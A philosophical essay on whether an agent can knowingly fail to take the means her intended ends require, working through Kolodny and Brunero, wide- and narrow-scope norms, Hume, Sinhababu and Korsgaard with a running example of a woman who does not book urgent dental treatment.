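# Can a rational agent knowingly fail its own instrumental norms?

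## What it would be to fail one's own instrumental norm

A person is instrumentally rational when she takes suitable means to whatever she is trying to achieve. Almost everyone who writes on practical reason thinks this is part of being rational, and some, in the Humean tradition, think it is the only part. They agree much less about how it fails. People plainly fail to do what their own aims require, but it is hard to say whether anyone can do so while seeing the whole situation clearly, and harder to say what has gone wrong in them if they can.

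A woman with an infected tooth intends to save it. She believes that she will save it only if she books treatment today, since her dentist goes away tomorrow and nobody else nearby can do the work. She has the number and a working phone, and the surgery answers calls until six, but she does not book that day.

### Three attitudes at one time

Kolodny and Brunero, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), give a definition of the failure that this story seems to describe. A person is instrumentally incoherent if, at some time t:

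- she intends at t to achieve an end E;
- she believes at t that she will achieve E only if she intends at t to take a means M;
- she does not intend at t to take M.

Here E is saving the tooth and M is booking the treatment. In a stricter version of the third line, the agent refuses to intend M rather than merely lacking the intention.

The first line is about intending an end, not wanting one. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) points out that it isn't irrational to want an end, even very strongly, and not take the necessary means. Someone who would love to speak Hungarian but never opens a grammar book has nothing to explain unless they have decided to learn it.

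Each part of the second line excludes a case that is not a failure. The means has to be necessary. A man who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly there may simply intend to go by sea, and if the woman could go to an emergency clinic on Saturday, she could skip today's call without incoherence. Intending the means has to be necessary too. In Kolodny and Brunero's example, a dentist intends to pull a tooth and believes that she can't do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. Similarly, if the woman's husband makes all the family's appointments, she can save her tooth without forming any intention about the booking.

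Finally, the intention has to be necessary now. A first-year doctoral student may believe that she will get her degree only if, years from now, she intends to hand in the final paperwork. She is not incoherent for lacking that intention today, since she can trust herself to form it when the time comes.

Under this last restriction, the woman's incoherence may last only a few minutes, though the story seems to spread it over a whole day. At noon she can leave the call unmade, and even undecided, without being incoherent, because she expects to deal with it before six. Her lack of an intention to call conflicts with her other two attitudes only towards six, when she believes she must call now or lose the tooth. By ten past, she presumably thinks the tooth is lost and has probably stopped intending to save it.

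Clear cases are therefore rarer than they seem, as Kolodny and Brunero note, crediting the philosopher Joseph Raz. Millgram, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Michael Bratman's book of that title, reaches the same conclusion differently. He argues that situations with exactly one way of doing something, and no leeway, are artificial, and that a person who balks at one means normally looks for another. Long projects leave even more leeway. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's example of getting into shape. How much exercise this takes is so vague that a run on any particular evening is hardly ever necessary. Someone who skips the run every evening for a year will not get fit, yet there may be no single evening on which she held all three attitudes. I suspect that much of what people call not following through is like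 this. Clear cases can still occur when something has a deadline, as the tooth does.

### Narrow and wide scope

There is considerable agreement that an incoherent agent violates some requirement, and rather less on how to write the requirement down. The narrow-scope norm runs: if you intend E, and believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M, then rationality requires you to intend M. The wide-scope norm requires only that you not combine the three attitudes. Write O for "rationality requires", I for intending, and B for the belief that E depends on intending M. The two norms then differ in where the O stands:

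- narrow scope: if I(E) and B, then O[I(M)]
- wide scope: O[if I(E) and B, then I(M)]

The difference between the narrow and wide norms matters when the end is bad. Suppose that a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Under the narrow norm, rationality then requires him to intend the murder. If people ought to do what rationality requires of them, he ought to intend it simply because he has the ambition and the belief. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most find it hard to accept. The wide norm avoids this result because it does not require him to intend the murder in particular. He can also satisfy it by giving up his intention to stay in power or by revising his belief.

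Wallace supports the wide reading with a comparison to logic. If you believe p and believe that p implies q, it doesn't follow that you ought to believe q, since your belief in p may be a bad one that you should drop. Logic constrains only the combination of beliefs. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, gives the practical norm the same form, on which you ought either to intend the necessary means or not to intend the end.

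The wide reading also has problems, which Kolodny and Brunero collect in *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement. If the ruler can give up neither his ambition nor his belief, he can comply only by intending the murder, and the unwelcome conclusion may follow after all. Bratman answers that the reason to be coherent depends on a reason to govern oneself, and lapses when one has lost the power to do so. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that a reason to do one of several things is a reason to do each of them, so the ruler would still have some reason to intend the murder. John Broome replies that a sandwich and suicide would both relieve hunger pangs, but a reason to relieve them is surely no reason for suicide.

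A third objection, about symmetry, is that the wide norm treats all ways of satisfying it alike. The woman could satisfy it by persuading herself at five to six that the tooth can wait, which seems worse than ringing the dentist. But the natural explanation is that she would be mishandling the evidence, which norms of belief already forbid.

This dispute matters less than one might expect to whether knowing failure is possible. The woman violates both norms shortly before six, though they differ in what she would have to do to comply. The case of the ruler gives good reason to prefer the wide version, which requires you to intend the means you believe necessary to an end you intend, or else to give up the end or the belief. Even Raz, who denies that there is any special instrumental kind of rationality, thinks that people who fail in this way are malfunctioning as agents. In his view, they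 fall short of the same standards that govern deliberation in general.

### Innocent explanations

An onlooker sees only that a woman did not make a phone call. This could happen in at least five ways without her knowingly failing the norm.

- She dropped the end. At some point in the afternoon she decided that the tooth could go. This is compliance, since giving up the end is one of the ways out. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author on whether a rational agent must preserve its goals, turns on the same point: an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has.
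- She doubts the means. She more or less believes that only today will do, but thinks there is a slim chance that some other dentist will fit her in. Kolodny and Brunero discuss a similar man, who believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, won't steal it, and thinks that he might just make it by bicycle. Perhaps he may rationally go on intending to arrive on time; or perhaps he now has only the aim of doing so, and no longer the intention.
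- She did not notice. She took herself to have settled on ringing when she had settled only on looking up the number. The three attitudes are all there, so she is incoherent, but she doesn't know it. Together with plain errors about the means, this belongs with what Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, counts as mistakes, as opposed to true practical irrationality.
- She was unable to act. She meant to ring and the line was dead. Then the intention was present and only the booking was missing. Raz makes a related point about people who fumble, drop things or mix up left and right: they often miss their ends, and nobody calls them irrational for it. Terror of dentists is a harder case, because it may stop her from forming the intention at all.
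- She only wished for the end. She would love to keep the tooth, but never committed herself to keeping it. Raz lists a number of things that keep a desire from becoming an end, among them laziness, self-doubt, a stronger desire for something else and the hope of getting the thing without trying.

One may wonder whether this list leaves any real cases of failure, since if she really intended to save the tooth, she would presumably have rung. Raz considers whether it can be his end to drink now from a glass on his desk if he does not reach for it. He grants that the answer is close to no for an end this simple, but says that even here inaction alone does not settle the matter. It also counts that he feels no conflict, guilt or puzzlement at his own stillness. Most ends are more complicated. They show in many attitudes and habits over time, and a person can lack some of these and still have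 the end.

Raz's leading example of the failure is less helpful than this reply. A woman has resolved to buy a certain car, knows that she cannot buy it without making an offer, and says cheerfully that she has no intention of ever making one. Raz is right that something has gone wrong, but the more cheerfully she disowns the offer, the harder it is to believe that she has resolved to buy the car. The woman with the tooth is a better example if she has spent the week chewing on the other side, has moved money to pay for the treatment, and sits looking at the phone at five to six, disgusted with herself. Even so, a sceptic can say that people feel guilty about mere wishes too. Raz shows that not acting doesn't prove she has given up her end, but he has not shown that she still has an intention rather than a wish.

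Raz takes from Nomy Arpaly the suggestion that a person may balk at the means because she has unconsciously realised that she should not pursue the end. Sometimes this amounts to giving up the end without knowing it, and then she is not irrational. But sometimes she is torn, willing neither to drop the end nor to pursue it, and Raz counts that paralysis as irrational even if we sympathise with her.

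### Akrasia and broken resolutions

Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what it is best to do. Akrasia and instrumental incoherence can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them. Suppose the woman judges it best to save the tooth but decides to let it go and spend the money on a weekend by the sea. She then books the last cabin on the ferry. She is akratic but instrumentally coherent. Wallace describes a similar character, who decides against his better judgement to get a bottle of rum and at midnight tracks down the one shop in town that will sell it. If he had decided to get the rum but not taken the steps he thought necessary, he would have been instrumentally incoherent as well as akratic.

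The reverse is possible too. Suppose she thinks she would be better off without the tooth, but out of vanity she intends to keep it. Six o'clock comes and she has formed no intention to ring. She is instrumentally incoherent even though, by her own judgement, she should not ring.

Weakness of will sometimes causes instrumental failure. Raz's example is a teacher who cares about teaching well and believes that detailed comments on essays are essential to it, but doesn't write them. But dithering can produce the same result without weakness of will. So evidence that people act against their better judgement doesn't by itself show that they fail the instrumental norm.

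A broken resolution is different again, because it involves a change of intention over time. On Monday the woman resolves to save the tooth and to ring on Thursday. On Thursday morning she thinks about the drill, and by lunch she has dropped both intentions. She may be feeble, but there need be no moment at which she intends to save the tooth, believes she must ring to save it, and does not intend to ring.

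Philosophers dispute whether she has broken some other norm. Paul reports that some think we ought not to reconsider our intentions without good reason, while Tenenbaum denies any strict rule of this kind and asks only that we not do it too much. Paul leans against Tenenbaum's view and suggests that treating every lapse as a problem might be the best way to avoid too many of them. Any such fault would lie in how her attitudes changed between Monday and Thursday, whereas the instrumental norm concerns how they fit together at one time.

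The remaining case is the woman shortly before six who still intends to keep her tooth, believes that she must decide now to call, and knows that she has not decided. It is an open question whether anyone can be in that state, or whether a full enough description would always reveal one of the innocent explanations. If she can be in it, her fault may ultimately be a conflict among her beliefs, as the philosophers called cognitivists hold, or her beliefs may be in order but fail to move her.

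## The Humean view: the will is the strongest desire

On the Humean view, a person wills whatever her desires and beliefs end up moving her to do, so nobody can be in the state the woman with the tooth seems to be in shortly before six. If she sits by the phone and does not ring, then she willed not to ring, and her supposed intention to save the tooth was only a wish, outweighed by other desires. Philosophers usually associate the view with David Hume, though Thomas Hobbes had published something close to it almost ninety years earlier.

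### Hobbes on the last appetite

In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes deliberation as a succession of appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about the same thing, which continues until we either do it or think it impossible. He defines the will as "the last appetite in deliberating", the one immediately before the action or omission. The will is therefore an act of willing, not a faculty that presides over the appetites. Hobbes accepts that animals have wills too, since they also waver between appetite and fear.

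The woman's afternoon fits this description well. At noon she wants to keep the tooth, at two she thinks about the drill, at four she hopes that it won't hurt much, and at six only fear is left. Her will is then not to make the call. Hobbes would count her desire at noon to save the tooth as an inclination, not a will. He grants that we do talk of a man who once had a will to do something and never did it, but says that this was properly only an inclination. He argues that if passing appetites could make an action voluntary, passing aversions could make the same action involuntary, and it would be both at once.

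Hobbes objected to the scholastic definition of the will as rational appetite because it implied that nobody could voluntarily act against reason. He defined the will as the last appetite, the one a person finally acts on. On his definition, she can voluntarily act against reason but cannot act against her will. However, being last is not the same as being strongest, and Hobbes doesn't explain why a particular appetite comes last. The natural explanation is that it had the most force, and for an account of force we have to turn to Hume.

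### Hume on reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that it cannot oppose a passion. By passions he means desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger and grief.

Hume's first argument considers two kinds of reasoning. We can reason about abstract relations, as in mathematics, or learn from experience what causes what. Mathematics alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. Knowledge of causes alone doesn't move us either, since it can't matter to me that one thing causes another if I am indifferent to both. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, we feel drawn to it or repelled, and the feeling spreads to whatever we believe are its causes and effects.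 Reasoning can direct this impulse but can't produce it. Since only a contrary impulse can restrain an impulse, reason can't restrain a passion either. So Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

The second argument is that reason is concerned with truth and falsehood, and only something that represents the world can be true or false. The woman's belief that the surgery answers calls until six represents the surgery's hours, and may be false. Hume says that a passion represents nothing. When he is angry, his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. This argument is less persuasive than the first, because the woman's fear is surely about the drill, and it may be a good or a poor response to how much the drill will hurt.

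Hume admits that we call passions unreasonable in two cases. We may fear or hope for something that doesn't exist, as the woman would if she dreaded a procedure that her dentist gave up years ago. Or we may choose means that won't achieve the end, as she would if she relied on salt water to cure the infection. Even then, strictly speaking, only the judgement is unreasonable. He adds that we lose such passions as soon as we see the mistake. If someone convinces me that a fruit tastes bad, I stop longing for it, and if I learn that an action won't get me what I want, I become indifferent to it.

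It follows that a passion not based on a false belief is not contrary to reason, however foolish it looks. Hume's most quoted example is a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. He adds that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater", which matters more here because "acknowledg'd" rules out error. The woman may agree that the tooth is worth far more to her than an evening without pain, and still want the evening more. Hume compares this to a one-pound weight that lifts a hundred pounds because of where it hangs. A small good can produce a large desire if circumstances favour it, and here the drill is close while the years of chewing are far away.

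So Hume can accept that people see what is good for them and do something else. "Men often act knowingly against their interest", he writes, and he explains this as a contest between calm passions and violent ones. The calm ones, such as love of life or a general desire for what is good, produce so little feeling that we mistake them for reason. The woman experiences a struggle between reason and fear, but on his account it is a struggle between a calm desire and a violent one. Sometimes the calm desire wins, and then we credit people with strength of mind. The strongest desire is therefore the one with the most power to move a person, which is not always the one she feels most.

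Later readers constructed the view that the will is the strongest desire from Hume's account of what moves us. In *Of liberty and necessity*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, Hume himself instead defines the will as the impression we are conscious of when we knowingly start a new movement of the body or a new perception of the mind, and he adds that it is not properly a passion.

### Did Hume accept an instrumental norm?

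Hume's remark about the lesser good concerns only what people want. If the woman prefers a painless evening to saving her tooth, and gets one by not making the call, she may be akratic, but she isn't instrumentally incoherent. Whether Hume would have thought instrumental incoherence irrational is a separate question.

Jean Hampton thought the remark also covered this case. According to Finlay's *Against All Reason?*, she took "greater good" to mean the means to the end one prefers, so that Hume would be denying that reason requires taking the means. Finlay calls this reading uncharitable because it makes Hume contradict himself about whether people can fail to take the means to their ends. Finlay knows of no passage where Hume says outright that such a failure would not be contrary to reason, but he thinks this plainly follows from Hume's claim that actions can neither conform to reason nor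 conflict with it.

Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, reaches the same conclusion from the structure of the arguments. If all reasoning is either mathematical or empirical, and neither kind has practical conclusions, then there is no practical reasoning, including practical means-end reasoning. Suppose I want a persimmon and realise there is one on top of the refrigerator. Most people would then want to fetch it, but on Millgram's reading of Hume, I am not irrational if I don't, even if I have no competing desire. People happen to be built so that their desires follow their beliefs about means, and a person built differently would not be making a mistake.

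Defenders of the more familiar reading point to the word "alone". Hume says that reason alone moves nobody, which seems to leave room for reasoning that starts from a desire. Millgram replies that nearly all reasoning needs premises, so if desires were merely among the premises, Hume would have shown nothing special about practical reasoning. This is a good reply, but it leaves Hume with an argument that begs the question, since anyone who believes in practical reasoning will deny that all reasoning is mathematical or empirical. Millgram concedes this and suggests that Hume found his premises obvious because he took thoughts to be something like pictures, which represent things by resembling them.

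Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, lists Korsgaard, John McDowell, John Broome and Donald Hubin among others who find no theory of practical reason in Hume. She also recommends keeping in mind that Hume was writing against Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston, who held that a wrongdoer in effect denies a truth. His narrow sense of "reason" suits that dispute. Someone can deny that people reason their way to actions in this sense and still accept that they direct their lives well or badly. *Hume and practical reason* goes further, defending a non-sceptical interpretation and attributing the sceptical one to Kantian presuppositions about what practical reason is for. On reason in Hume's narrow sense, though, the text better supports Millgram.

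If Millgram is right, the historical Hume and the strongest-desire view rule out knowing failure in different ways. The man who ignores the persimmon knows the means to what he wants but has no inclination to take it, and Hume denies only that he violates a norm. On the strongest-desire view, there may well be a norm, but nobody can get into the state it forbids.

### Three claims that people call Humean

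Most of Hume's modern followers do accept an instrumental norm, and whether they can also accept that people knowingly violate it depends on which of his ideas they have kept. Three claims often go under his name:

- the motivation claim: nobody acts without some desire that moves her to act;
- the reasons claim: what a person has reason to do depends on what she desires;
- the strongest-desire view: what a person wills is whatever her strongest desire, together with her beliefs, moves her to do.

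Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, defends the motivation claim with an argument about goals. A mismatch with the world is a ground for changing a belief, whereas a mismatch between a goal and the world is a ground for changing the world. A motive involves having a goal, so Smith concludes that no belief can be a motive. Yet he also thinks that followers of Hume should accept an irreducible instrumental norm. In his example, a man wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is one, but has no desire to buy that painting. The man's beliefs and his way of forming new ones may all be in order, but he is still irrational in "a fairly gross" way. Smith compares him to someone who doesn't draw an obvious conclusion from his beliefs.

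The motivation claim is consistent with this man's case. It implies that if he buys the painting, some desire moved him, but not that a desire and a suitable belief always produce a desire for the means.

The reasons claim doesn't rule him out either, because it is about what people have reason to do, not what they will do. In Mason's example, someone who wants to finish a scarf quickly has a reason to choose thick yarn. She may still choose the thin yarn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose strongest desire is for health but who, out of habit, intends to smoke. On a theory that bases his reasons on his strongest desires, he ought not to smoke, but the theory is consistent with his smoking anyway.

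People confuse these claims partly because a well-known argument leads from the first to the second. If having a reason requires being motivated, and being motivated requires a desire, then having a reason requires a desire. Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, advises Humeans to stop relying on this argument. With or without it, they can hold both claims and still believe that people sometimes see what their ends require and don't do it, a possibility that only the strongest-desire view rules out.

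### The rule in numbers

Sinhababu states a rule for what agents will do that makes the strongest-desire view precise. Each desire pushes for or against an act with a force that depends on how strong the desire is and how likely the agent thinks the act is to satisfy it. Add up the forces, and the agent does the act with the highest total, where doing nothing counts as an act. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of her desires, and p₁(a), p₂(a) and so on are the probabilities she gives to satisfying each of them by doing a, the total for a is

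M(a) = s₁ × p₁(a) + s₂ × p₂(a) + …

Suppose the woman's desire to keep the tooth has strength 10 and her desire to avoid the drill has strength 12. She thinks that if she books, the treatment has a 90 per cent chance of saving the tooth and she will certainly face the drill. If she doesn't book, she will certainly lose the tooth and escape the drill. Then:

- booking: 10 × 0.9 + 12 × 0 = 9
- not booking: 10 × 0 + 12 × 1 = 12

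She does not book. Had the fear been 8, she would have.

An onlooker who knows her beliefs, and knows that only these two desires are in play, can infer very little from her not booking treatment. He can tell that her fear was at least nine-tenths as strong as her wish to keep the tooth, so it outweighed the wish once she had allowed for the chance that treatment would fail. He can't tell by how much, and she would have made the same choice if both desires had been twice as strong. If he doesn't know her beliefs, he can infer even less. She may want to keep the tooth with strength 100 but think that treatment has only a one-in-twenty chance of working, which gives booking a total of 5. She can therefore behave the same way whether she doesn't care about the tooth or has little hope of saving it. Anyone who tries to infer a machine's goals from its behaviour meets the same difficulty.

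The rule also accounts for things that seemed to show a real intention. Earlier in the week the woman moved money to pay for the treatment. Suppose this took half a unit of trouble and, as she then saw it, raised her chance of keeping the tooth by a fifth. Since her desire to keep the tooth has strength 10, the total in favour was 2, so she moved the money. Her fear didn't count against this, because moving money doesn't hurt. At five to six she is disgusted with herself because she still wants to keep the tooth, even though her fear, at strength 12, has outweighed that desire. On this account she has cared about the tooth all week, but acted on that only while the drawbacks were small enough.

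The Humean can identify her intention to save the tooth with either her strongest desire or her desire to keep the tooth. In the first case, she has no such intention at five to six, because her strongest desire then is to avoid the drill. In the second, she still has the intention, but she violates no norm by acting on a stronger desire, any more than she would by longing to speak Hungarian and not learning it. Either way, the three attitudes that make up instrumental incoherence never occur together.

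The rule excludes knowing failure only when combined with the further claim that what the woman wills is whatever most strongly moves her. One could instead hold that an intention is a different kind of state from a desire, such as a settled plan, and that a strong desire sometimes defeats it. The rule might then correctly describe what she does while she goes on intending something else. The further claim is attractive if one doubts that willing could be anything else, but the arithmetic doesn't support it.

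The multiplication also passes the strength of a desire for an end on to every act that the agent thinks will help, in exact proportion to how much she thinks it will help. The instrumental norm requires something close to this, but here it is a law about how she works. If Smith's man in front of the Picasso is possible, the law has exceptions, because he has a desire and is sure of the means but feels no pull towards them at all.

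### Preference defined by choice

On Hume's own view, the "strongest" desire means more than "the one she acted on", so the rule is not empty. He thinks we can often predict what people will do from their character and motives, and he observes that generals count on their soldiers' courage and merchants on their agents' honesty. If we know how the woman has dealt with needles and blood tests on other occasions, we can guess before six that she won't ring, and we might be wrong.

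On one reading of decision theory, however, wanting and doing are connected by definition. Decision theory shows that if an agent's preferences among options meet certain consistency conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising expected value. Preferences can be understood as states of mind that cause choices, but many economists, following Paul Samuelson, have taken them to be patterns in the choices themselves. On this revealed-preference reading, "the woman prefers not ringing to ringing" means that she doesn't ring when she could do either.

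No single choice can then go against preference, since the choice fixes the preference. Her disgust with herself isn't evidence against that preference, and neither would be a signed statement that she would rather ring. This result is much easier to get than the Humean one, because it follows from a definition, which nothing she could do at five to six would falsify. Sinhababu's rule would be false if sheer habit had kept her from the phone against the balance of her desires. The definition is also less informative, since it ranks two acts but leaves open whether she was afraid, had given up hope or had stopped caring about the tooth.

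Inconsistency can appear only across several choices. Suppose the woman chooses a root canal over an extraction to keep the tooth, an extraction over nothing to end the infection, and nothing over a root canal to avoid the drill. No ranking fits all three choices. If she would also pay £5 for each switch to the option she chooses, someone can exploit her. Starting with an appointment for a root canal, she pays to cancel it, pays again to book an extraction, and pays a third time to change the extraction to a root canal. She ends up with her original appointment and £15 less.

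That looks irrational, and perhaps it is, but each payment bought her something she preferred at the time. The cycle shows that something is wrong with the three choices together, but not which one is mistaken. It also doesn't show that she noticed. She may have changed her mind between one choice and the next. Or "nothing" may have meant a few more months with her tooth when the alternative was the drill, and living with an infection when the alternative was the pliers. In that case she faced four options, not three, and a single ranking can fit all her choices. An observer who can redescribe options this freely can make any behaviour consistent. Even a real cycle need not involve instrumental incoherence at any moment.

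Hume is sometimes seen as an ancestor of this view. Sugden (2005), in *Why rationality is not a consequence of Hume's theory of choice*, argues that nothing in the *Treatise* implies that people's choices will be consistent in the sense the theory requires. Sugden counts behaviour as non-rational only if it systematically violates the consistency conditions and the causes of the choices could not credibly serve as reasons for them. The second test is useful in the case of the woman who turns down the root canal. A sudden mental picture of the drill may well explain her choice, but she would hardly offer it as her reason. Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, adds that Hume denies that actions can be rational at all, and that Hume's theory is complete without the idea of rational action.

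This view has the most trouble with preferences that change over time. On Monday, with the dentist three days away, the woman's fear might have a strength of only 6 against her desire of 9 for the treatment, so she would bind herself to it then if she could. On Thursday the fear is 12 and she lets the call go. *Decision and time from a Humean point of view* derives both steady and unsteady choice from Hume's idea that nearness shapes desire, so his psychology predicts reversals of this kind. Sugden, in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, concludes that Hume's theory of mind doesn't support calling Monday's preference the true one and Thursday's an error, although Hume himself says something similar when he writes about justice and the need for government. By the rule, the woman did what she most wanted on both days. A Humean needs some standard other than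 the winning desire to say that she went wrong on Thursday, and Korsgaard argues that no Humean is entitled to one.

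## Korsgaard's objection and the Humean replies

Korsgaard thinks that anyone who identifies a person's ends with what she most wants has no standard by which the woman with the infected tooth went wrong on Thursday. Korsgaard made the argument against Hume in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* and widened it two years later in *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), a lecture about the view that reason tells each of us to get as much satisfaction as we can. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

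1. A person's end is whatever she most wants.
2. What she most wants is whatever moves her to act, given her beliefs about means.
3. So if she doesn't take the means to some supposed end, either she wanted something else more, and it was not her end, or she misjudged the means.
4. If it was not her end, the instrumental norm did not apply. If she misjudged the means, what she did made sense by her own lights.
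5. So nobody can violate the norm by her own lights.
6. A principle that nobody can violate by her own lights only describes what beliefs about means cause people to do.
7. So "you ought to take the means" is a kind of prediction.

Step 5 uses the word "can" because Korsgaard's charge, in the passage that Sinhababu quotes, is that Hume has to say people are unable to violate the norm, not merely that they never happen to. Step 6 assumes that a norm must be possible to break. A Humean might reject this, accepting that nobody knowingly fails to follow the norm but denying that this undermines the norm. But the two most developed Humean replies reject step 3 and accept that people do knowingly fail.

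### Vinegar, heroin and the dentist

Step 4 depends on the contrast between a mistake and true practical irrationality. Korsgaard imagines someone who mistakes a glass of white vinegar for vodka and adds a little dry vermouth and some olives. She isn't irrational, because mixing the drink would make sense if the glass held vodka. Nothing is wrong with her will; she just has a false belief about what is in the glass.

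We are right to tell this drinker that she doesn't really want what is in the glass. Korsgaard argues that many people who think reason is purely a matter of means and ends have to say the same of a heroin addict. They hold both that reason requires only taking the means to one's ends and that it requires getting the most satisfaction overall. These claims seem to conflict, since plenty of people have ends that will make them miserable. The conflict disappears if nobody really wants what will make him miserable. In that case, the addict only thinks he wants heroin, because addiction has clouded his view of his own desires.

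Korsgaard finds this picture of human desire "not only false but hilarious". In an ordinary sense of the word, the addict obviously wants heroin. She suggests that people are tempted to deny this because they think he wouldn't want it if he reasoned well, so they treat him as already having the desires that good reasoning would have produced. If the picture were true, he would take heroin only while he believed it was consistent with his happiness. Like the vinegar drinker, he would be acting sensibly on a false belief, though addiction might have caused his.

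Korsgaard uses a dental example to show what then happens to the word "ought". Suppose a friend tells the woman that she really ought to see a dentist. If the norm only describes what beliefs about means cause, the friend can only mean that she would be moved to go if she understood that her happiness depended on it. We use "ought" in that way when we say that a colleague who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he isn't home, something has gone wrong, but nobody concludes that he has reasoned badly. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) raises a similar worry using the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who commands only what would happen anyway.

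Korsgaard adds that many true generalisations about what moves people are not requirements of reason. If people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, we wouldn't infer that they ought to.

The point about stamping is a bigger problem for Humeans than the numbered argument, because it holds even if step 5 is false. If beliefs about means move people nearly always, rather than always, the woman who doesn't ring may be one of the exceptions. But a man who takes criticism calmly would be an exception to the generalisation about stamping, and a Humean still has to explain why she is at fault and he isn't. A Humean therefore has to show both that people can see the means to what they want and not take them, and that this counts as failure by those people's own standard.

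### Howard

Korsgaard imagines Howard, a man in his thirties who won't live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now, but who refuses because he has a horror of injections. She rules out explanations that would excuse his refusal. Howard would have the treatment if it weren't for the horror, he has no secret wish to die young, he hasn't miscalculated, and he agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding the needle.

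Most people would call Howard irrational for refusing the injections. The strongest-desire view implies that he isn't, because he most wanted to avoid them and refusing is an effective way to do that.

It is less clear that Howard fails the instrumental norm in particular. Korsgaard stipulates what he thinks good and what would move him without the horror, but neither implies that he still intends to live past fifty. If he has given up that aim, he complies with the norm, and his fault is akrasia. If he instead goes on paying into a pension that starts at sixty-five and fully intends to collect it, he looks much more like the woman at five to six. On the strongest-desire view, neither Howard can go wrong unless his beliefs are at fault, but only the Howard with the pension would be instrumentally incoherent.

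Korsgaard recognizes that a Humean could avoid her objection by distinguishing a person's ends from what he actually pursues. The Humean could say that Howard's ends are the things he has reason to want, but this requires a standard for desires, which Humeans are supposed to do without. Or the Humean could say that Howard really wants a long life and only locally wants to avoid the needle. Korsgaard replies that we would then need a requirement to do what one really wants even when tempted not to, which also goes beyond taking the means to one's ends. Sinhababu agrees that Humeans can't use a standard for desires, but he thinks they can distinguish what Howard wants locally from what he wants in general.

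### Lasting strength and momentary force

Sinhababu begins by conceding that if people always do what they expect to satisfy their desires best, and it is rational to do so, then everyone always acts rationally, provided "desire" means the same in both claims. He keeps both claims but measures desires differently in each. What a person does depends on the force her desires have when she acts, but what it is rational for her to do depends on their lasting strength, which he calls dispositional strength.

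A person's desires have a lasting strength even when she isn't thinking about them. Sinhababu's example is a shopkeeper who wants Ireland to be free more than she wants any amount of money, even while she is minding the store or in a dreamless sleep. Lasting strengths also explain why some news moves a person more than other news. Learning how to meet old friends would move Sinhababu, learning how to get chewing gum would move him less, and learning how to get Styrofoam would not move him at all.

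Momentary force, by contrast, varies with what a person sees and imagines. Sinhababu wants a chocolate dessert more urgently when he sees it on the tray, and wants to stay in bed more urgently when he feels its warmth. He takes the explanation from Hume, who thought we imagine near things more vividly than distant ones, which makes our passions for them more violent. Howard probably has a vivid mental picture of the needle and a dim one of himself as a happy man of sixty. These pictures aren't beliefs, so he may not be mistaken about anything.

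Suppose a man wants to stay healthy with a lasting strength of 6 and wants cake with a lasting strength of 4. For simplicity, suppose also that he is certain he will stay healthy if and only if he refuses the cake. Then a waiter brings the cake, and the sight of it doubles the force of his desire to eat it.

| | Lasting strength | Force with the cake in view |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 6 | 6 |
| Eat | 4 | 8 |

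He eats the cake, and it would have been rational to refuse it. To put this in the symbols of Sinhababu's rule, let s₁, s₂ and so on now stand for lasting strengths, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the factors by which vividness multiplies their force. The rational act is the one with the highest R, and the act she performs is the one with the highest M:

- R(a) = s₁ × p₁(a) + s₂ × p₂(a) + …
- M(a) = v₁ × s₁ × p₁(a) + v₂ × s₂ × p₂(a) + …

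If vividness multiplies every desire equally, R and M pick the same act. In the restaurant, the man eats the cake only if seeing it multiplies the force of his desire for it by more than 1.5. If seeing it doubles that force to 8, but he also pictures a hospital ward so clearly that the force of his desire for health doubles to 12, he refuses.

His beliefs matter too. Suppose he thinks one slice would leave him an even chance of staying healthy. If his desires are weighed by their lasting strength, eating is then worth 6 × 0.5 + 4 = 7 and refusing is worth 6, so he should eat. Someone who knows only that he ate therefore can't tell whether he lapsed or made a sensible decision.

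Sinhababu's theory lets a Humean find fault with the woman on Thursday. If Monday's strengths were the lasting ones, ringing was the rational thing to do, by 9 to 6, and she failed to ring only because nearness had doubled the force of her fear.

The man in the restaurant may not know that he is going wrong, since he may sincerely believe that he cares more about cake than about his health. But he could know it, because vividness can change the force of a desire without changing any belief. Sinhababu's recovering smoker has most of the relevant knowledge. He wants to quit more than he wants to smoke, and he avoids smoky places because he knows that the smell will intensify the craving. If he ends up in a smoky bar anyway, he may light a cigarette without forgetting any of this. Sinhababu's view can therefore allow for knowing failure, which the strongest-desire view could not.

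An agent can be irrational by Sinhababu's measure without failing the instrumental norm. The man with the cake may never have formed any intention about his health. He decided to eat the cake and picks up the fork, so he is instrumentally coherent. The reverse can also happen, as it can with akrasia. A man who intended to give up cake but didn't intend the means he thought necessary would be instrumentally incoherent, even if his lasting desire for cake were stronger than his lasting desire for health.

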